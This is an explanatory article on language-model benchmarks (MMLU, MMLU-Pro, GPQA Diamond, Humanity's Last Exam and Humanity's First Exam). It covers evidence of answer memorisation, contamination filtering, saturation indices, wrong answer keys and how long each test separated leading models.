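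Gema and colleagues suspected that some earlier models had memorised answers. In professional law and formal logic, models matched the answer key about as often on flawed questions as on sound ones, or more often. The auditors reasoned that a model should not be able to match the key on a flawed question, so one that did may have seen the answers in training.

This reasoning works for questions with wrong keys, but those two subjects have very few. Of the 31 flawed questions in the two samples, 20 have several correct options, including the recorded answer, and a model that knows the subject will often choose the recorded one. Another six are unclear, but a model may guess the intended meaning. The other five, three with a wrong key and two with no correct option, are far too few to reveal memorisation.

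Virology is a better place to look for memorisation, since a third of its questions have a wrong answer in the key. In the first release, GPT-4o matched the key on 56 of the 100 virology questions. It got 39 (91%) of the 43 sound questions right, so it matched the key on only 17 (30%) of the 57 flawed ones, which is not much better than guessing. A model that had memorised the key would have matched nearly all of them, so GPT-4o evidently had not. It could still have seen the original textbook quiz, but this test would not detect that because the quiz has the right answers.

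Individual questions can provide similar evidence. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* collects 71 models' answers to nearly 14,000 MMLU questions. One law question concerns a candidate who failed to gather enough signatures to get on the ballot. The answer key lists D, but none of the 71 models chose it. Five of the six sample answers shown are B. The key may be wrong or the question may be hard, but none of these models can have memorised the listed answer. The collection doesn't include o1 or R1.

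The main evidence for R1 is DeepSeek's account of how it prepared the training data. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten words with a test question or its reference solution. The filter cut about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledged that the filter can't catch paraphrases and that tests released before 2024, such as MMLU, may therefore be contaminated.

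The filter may also have missed short questions. The complete MMLU question "Judaism regards sexuality as" has only four words, so a ten-word match could catch it only if DeepSeek included the answer options. Answers may also have reached R1 indirectly. DeepSeek found that some web pages used to train its base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which may have passed on some of those models' knowledge. Such text could restate an MMLU question's content without matching ten words in a row.

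## The move to MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

MMLU was still a standard test when o1 appeared. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that leading models did so well on the mathematics tests MATH and GSM8K that these tests no longer distinguished between them. It did not say this about MMLU, and it reported o1's MMLU score. OpenAI also reported an English MMLU score for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but other developers were starting to drop the test. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) include MMMLU, OpenAI's translated version of the test, but not the English original. DeepSeek reported MMLU-Redux and MMLU-Pro scores for its May 2025 update to R1.

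Translation leaves models more room to improve, but a faithful translation of a question keeps any error in its answer key.

### Measuring saturation

Whether MMLU was saturated depends on the definition. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still score higher. They reject human performance as a criterion, since models can exceed the human level and still differ from one another.

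Their saturation index runs from 0 to 1. For a test with n questions, on which the best model scores s₁ and the fifth best s₅, the index is

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}.

R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the n in the ordinary standard error formula with √n so that very large tests would not dominate the results. An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation.

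Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 reached that level. The share was 42.9% among tests less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the link between age and the index was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 tests were private. It also didn't matter whether models chose from a list or wrote their own answers. Larger tests had lower indices, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when a test is larger.

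The formula gives an ambiguous result for MMLU. The index is only moderate, at 0.50, for five leading models from January 2025: o1 (91.8%), R1 and o1-preview (both 90.8%), GPT-4o (88.7%) and Llama 3.1 405B (88.6%). For o1 and R1 alone, the index is 0.93. If the formula used n instead of √n, the index for the five models would be practically zero, because 3.2 points is a very large gap on a test of 14,042 questions.

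Using √n treats MMLU as if it had about 118 questions. This greatly overstates the sampling error, but the resulting standard error of nearly four points is not much larger than the score differences that testing methods can cause. When Akhtar and colleagues used n instead, only 18.3% of the benchmarks in their study stayed in the same saturation category, though their order changed little.

The index also leaves out half of the definition, which is how close scores are to the ceiling. It uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it measures only how tightly the leading models' scores cluster. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, gets 0.99 even though its leading models score only about 79%.

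### MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro, the first successor, appeared when MMLU scores had stagnated but not yet saturated. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) observed in *MMLU-Pro* that the best models had barely improved on MMLU since GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. They suggested that flawed questions had lowered the highest achievable score and that leading models had reached it. A few months later, o1 scored 92%, which showed that those models had not reached the limit.

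Their other two criticisms of MMLU hold up better. Four options make guessing too easy, and most questions test knowledge more than reasoning. To address the second, they gave MMLU to eight small models and discarded the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. This removed 60% of the business questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. They then added questions from a website of worked science and engineering problems and from two existing datasets, TheoremQA and SciBench.

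GPT-4 Turbo generated extra options, intended to be wrong, to bring each question up to ten. Some were correct, so Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro flagged possible cases, which human experts checked. The experts removed the faulty options, which is why 17% of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions have fewer than ten. Random guessing scores about 11%, compared with 25% on MMLU.

The changes widened the gaps between models' scores. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 2.2 points on MMLU and by 8.9 on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 72.6%. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but by only 1.5 on MMLU. MMLU-Pro scores also depended less on the wording of the prompt, typically varying by about two points across 24 prompts, compared with four or five on MMLU.

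The filter tended to keep questions with wrong answer keys, because it discarded questions that models got right, and a model that knows the correct answer to a miskeyed question is marked wrong. The reviewers found 350 incorrect answers among the 8,051 MMLU questions that remained, or 4.3%. The audit by Gema and colleagues put the share of wrong keys in the whole test at 1.42%. Filtering can explain only part of the difference, and the two groups of reviewers probably also judged some questions differently.

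The experts corrected or removed the errors they found, but Gema and colleagues reported, without giving a count, that some of MMLU's errors persist in MMLU-Pro. The law questions are a likely place to find them, because they all come from MMLU, where many law questions don't name a jurisdiction. But when Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes, they attributed only 2% to errors in the answers or labels. That would be about half a percent of all MMLU-Pro questions, though the estimate rests on two or three cases.

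R1 scored 84.0% on MMLU-Pro. OpenAI's September 2024 results for o1 don't include the test. By mid-2026 the top models scored about 91%, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site Codesota. That figure is rough, and the page has inconsistent numbers for other scores, but top scores on MMLU-Pro appear to be about where they were on MMLU when R1 came out.

### GPQA

MMLU's questions came from free websites, so a model could have seen them in training and a person could often look up the answer. GPQA, which David Rein and colleagues released in November 2023, has 448 new multiple-choice questions by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Its full name begins with "Google-proof" because the questions are meant to be too hard for a skilled person from another field, even with web access. Such people scored 34%, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for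 LLM Evaluation* (2024), although they spent more than half an hour on a typical question.

On GPQA, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Some of the remaining questions may have disputable answers. For this reason, GPQA Diamond includes only 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key would rarely pass this check, because both experts would have to make the same mistake as the question's author.

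OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and reported that o1 was the first model to beat them. It scored 77.3% on a single try, compared with 71.5% for R1 and 50.6% for GPT-4o. o1 scored 92.8% in physics but 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI cautioned that the result showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than a PhD in every respect.

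These gaps were much wider than on MMLU, but they didn't last. In a 2025 snapshot by Akhtar and colleagues, the top five models on GPQA Diamond scored between 82.9% (GLM 4.6) and 87.7% (Grok 4). On 198 questions, that 4.8-point gap amounts to fewer than ten questions and only about 1.4 ordinary standard errors. Their formula gives an index of 0.88. The study's table lists 564 questions for Diamond, but the index is high with either number. GPQA Diamond therefore lost much of its ability to rank the leading models while they still scored below 90%, mainly because it has so few questions. Models released in 2026 have probably scored higher.

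### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, the first author of the MMLU paper, helped to organise a much harder replacement, Humanity's Last Exam. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI began inviting specialists to submit questions in September 2024. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, they offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to everyone whose question was accepted.

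The organisers tested each question on leading models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. Reviewers then assessed the remaining questions in two stages, and the public could report errors before the organisers settled on a final set of 2,500 (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025, and later accounts). The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had learned the public ones. Many questions require an exact answer and offer no options, which makes guessing much harder.

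On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 about 8%. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) attributes these low scores to how the questions were selected. A model that helped screen the questions starts near zero by design, whatever its general ability, and gets a question right only if its answer changes between tries. R1's score is a better measure of difficulty because DeepSeek released the model after submissions had closed. R1 scored 8.5%, so the questions were hard for a new model too, although models often get the same questions wrong.

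#### Errors in the answer key

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys, and more so than in MMLU-Pro because the screening models were much better. Suppose that people submit 1,000 questions, that 50 have wrong keys, and that the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The screen then keeps 190 sound questions and nearly all 50 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers then have to catch these errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

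FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing an agent on it. In July 2025 it reported that 29% (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed research. FutureHouse blamed the incentives for question writers, as quoted in the forum thread *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the recorded answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a few atoms. In the same thread, Metacelsus cited it as a "gotcha" rather than a deep question.

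The exam team revised its paper in response. In its own check of chemistry, biology and health questions, experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% when counted in a way closer to FutureHouse's, so the two groups' estimates were not far apart. An answer that conflicts with a published paper isn't always wrong, but even 18% is more than ten times the rate of wrong answer keys in MMLU.

The problem extends beyond chemistry and biology to physics. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions, 16 of which had incorrect or physically impossible answers. All 99 required several steps of reasoning and an exact answer, so they don't represent the whole physics section. If the same error rate held across that section, a perfect solver would score only about 84% on it.

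FutureHouse published a smaller, vetted set of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team released *HLE-Verified*, which repairs some questions and sets others aside as disputed. Most published scores still refer to the original exam.

#### Scores since 2025

OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can search the web, scored 26% within weeks of the exam's release (McKenna, 2025, *OpenAI's deep research can complete 26% of Humanity's Last Exam*). A year later, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 38.3%, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Marc Roth are joint winners of Humanity's Last Exam*. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives 48.4% for Gemini 3, probably for a different version or setting.

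There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists scores reported by the models' developers. The highest score up to June 2026 is 54.0%, for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 in April, followed by 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7. Test conditions vary across the list, so the order of the models is uncertain, but the rise from 8% is far too large for these differences to explain.

### How long each test lasted

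| Test | Release | Best score at release (%) | o1 (%) | R1 (%) | Later high score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 48.9 | 91.8–92.3 | 90.8 | 93.3 (o3, 2025) |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 38.8 | 75.7–77.3 | 71.5 | 87.7 (Grok 4, 2025) |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6 | – | 84.0 | about 91 (mid-2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 | 54.0 (Kimi K2.6, April 2026) |

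MMLU clearly separated the leading models for at least two and a half years, until GPT-4. After that, their scores were close together until o1 pulled ahead. GPQA Diamond separated the leading models for about two years. MMLU-Pro started with GPT-4o at 72.6%, which left much less room for improvement than the other benchmarks had, and the top models took about two years to reach 91%.

Humanity's Last Exam is less saturated so far. Akhtar and colleagues found a gap of 11.4 points between the first- and fifth-ranked models and an index of only 0.22. But its wrong answer keys will matter more as scores rise. A model that scores 8% has so many real failures that the flawed questions hardly affect the comparison. If models reach 80%, those questions could account for most of the answers marked wrong, as they may have done for o1 on MMLU.

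### Consistency on easy questions

Questions that most people find easy can also separate models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 of them, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. An original qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so this test also selects for questions that models get wrong, though much less strictly than Humanity's Last Exam.

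*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on a single try. By that measure, the test was nearly saturated on the day it came out. When a model had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the spread between them grew from about two points to about twelve (80.5% to 92.4%). GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score.

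Small error rates add up under this rule because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers all right only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, and longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

The usual MMLU score doesn't measure this kind of unreliability. R1's 90.8% is its single-try accuracy, and a model could get the same score by always missing the same 9% of questions or by occasionally missing almost any of them.
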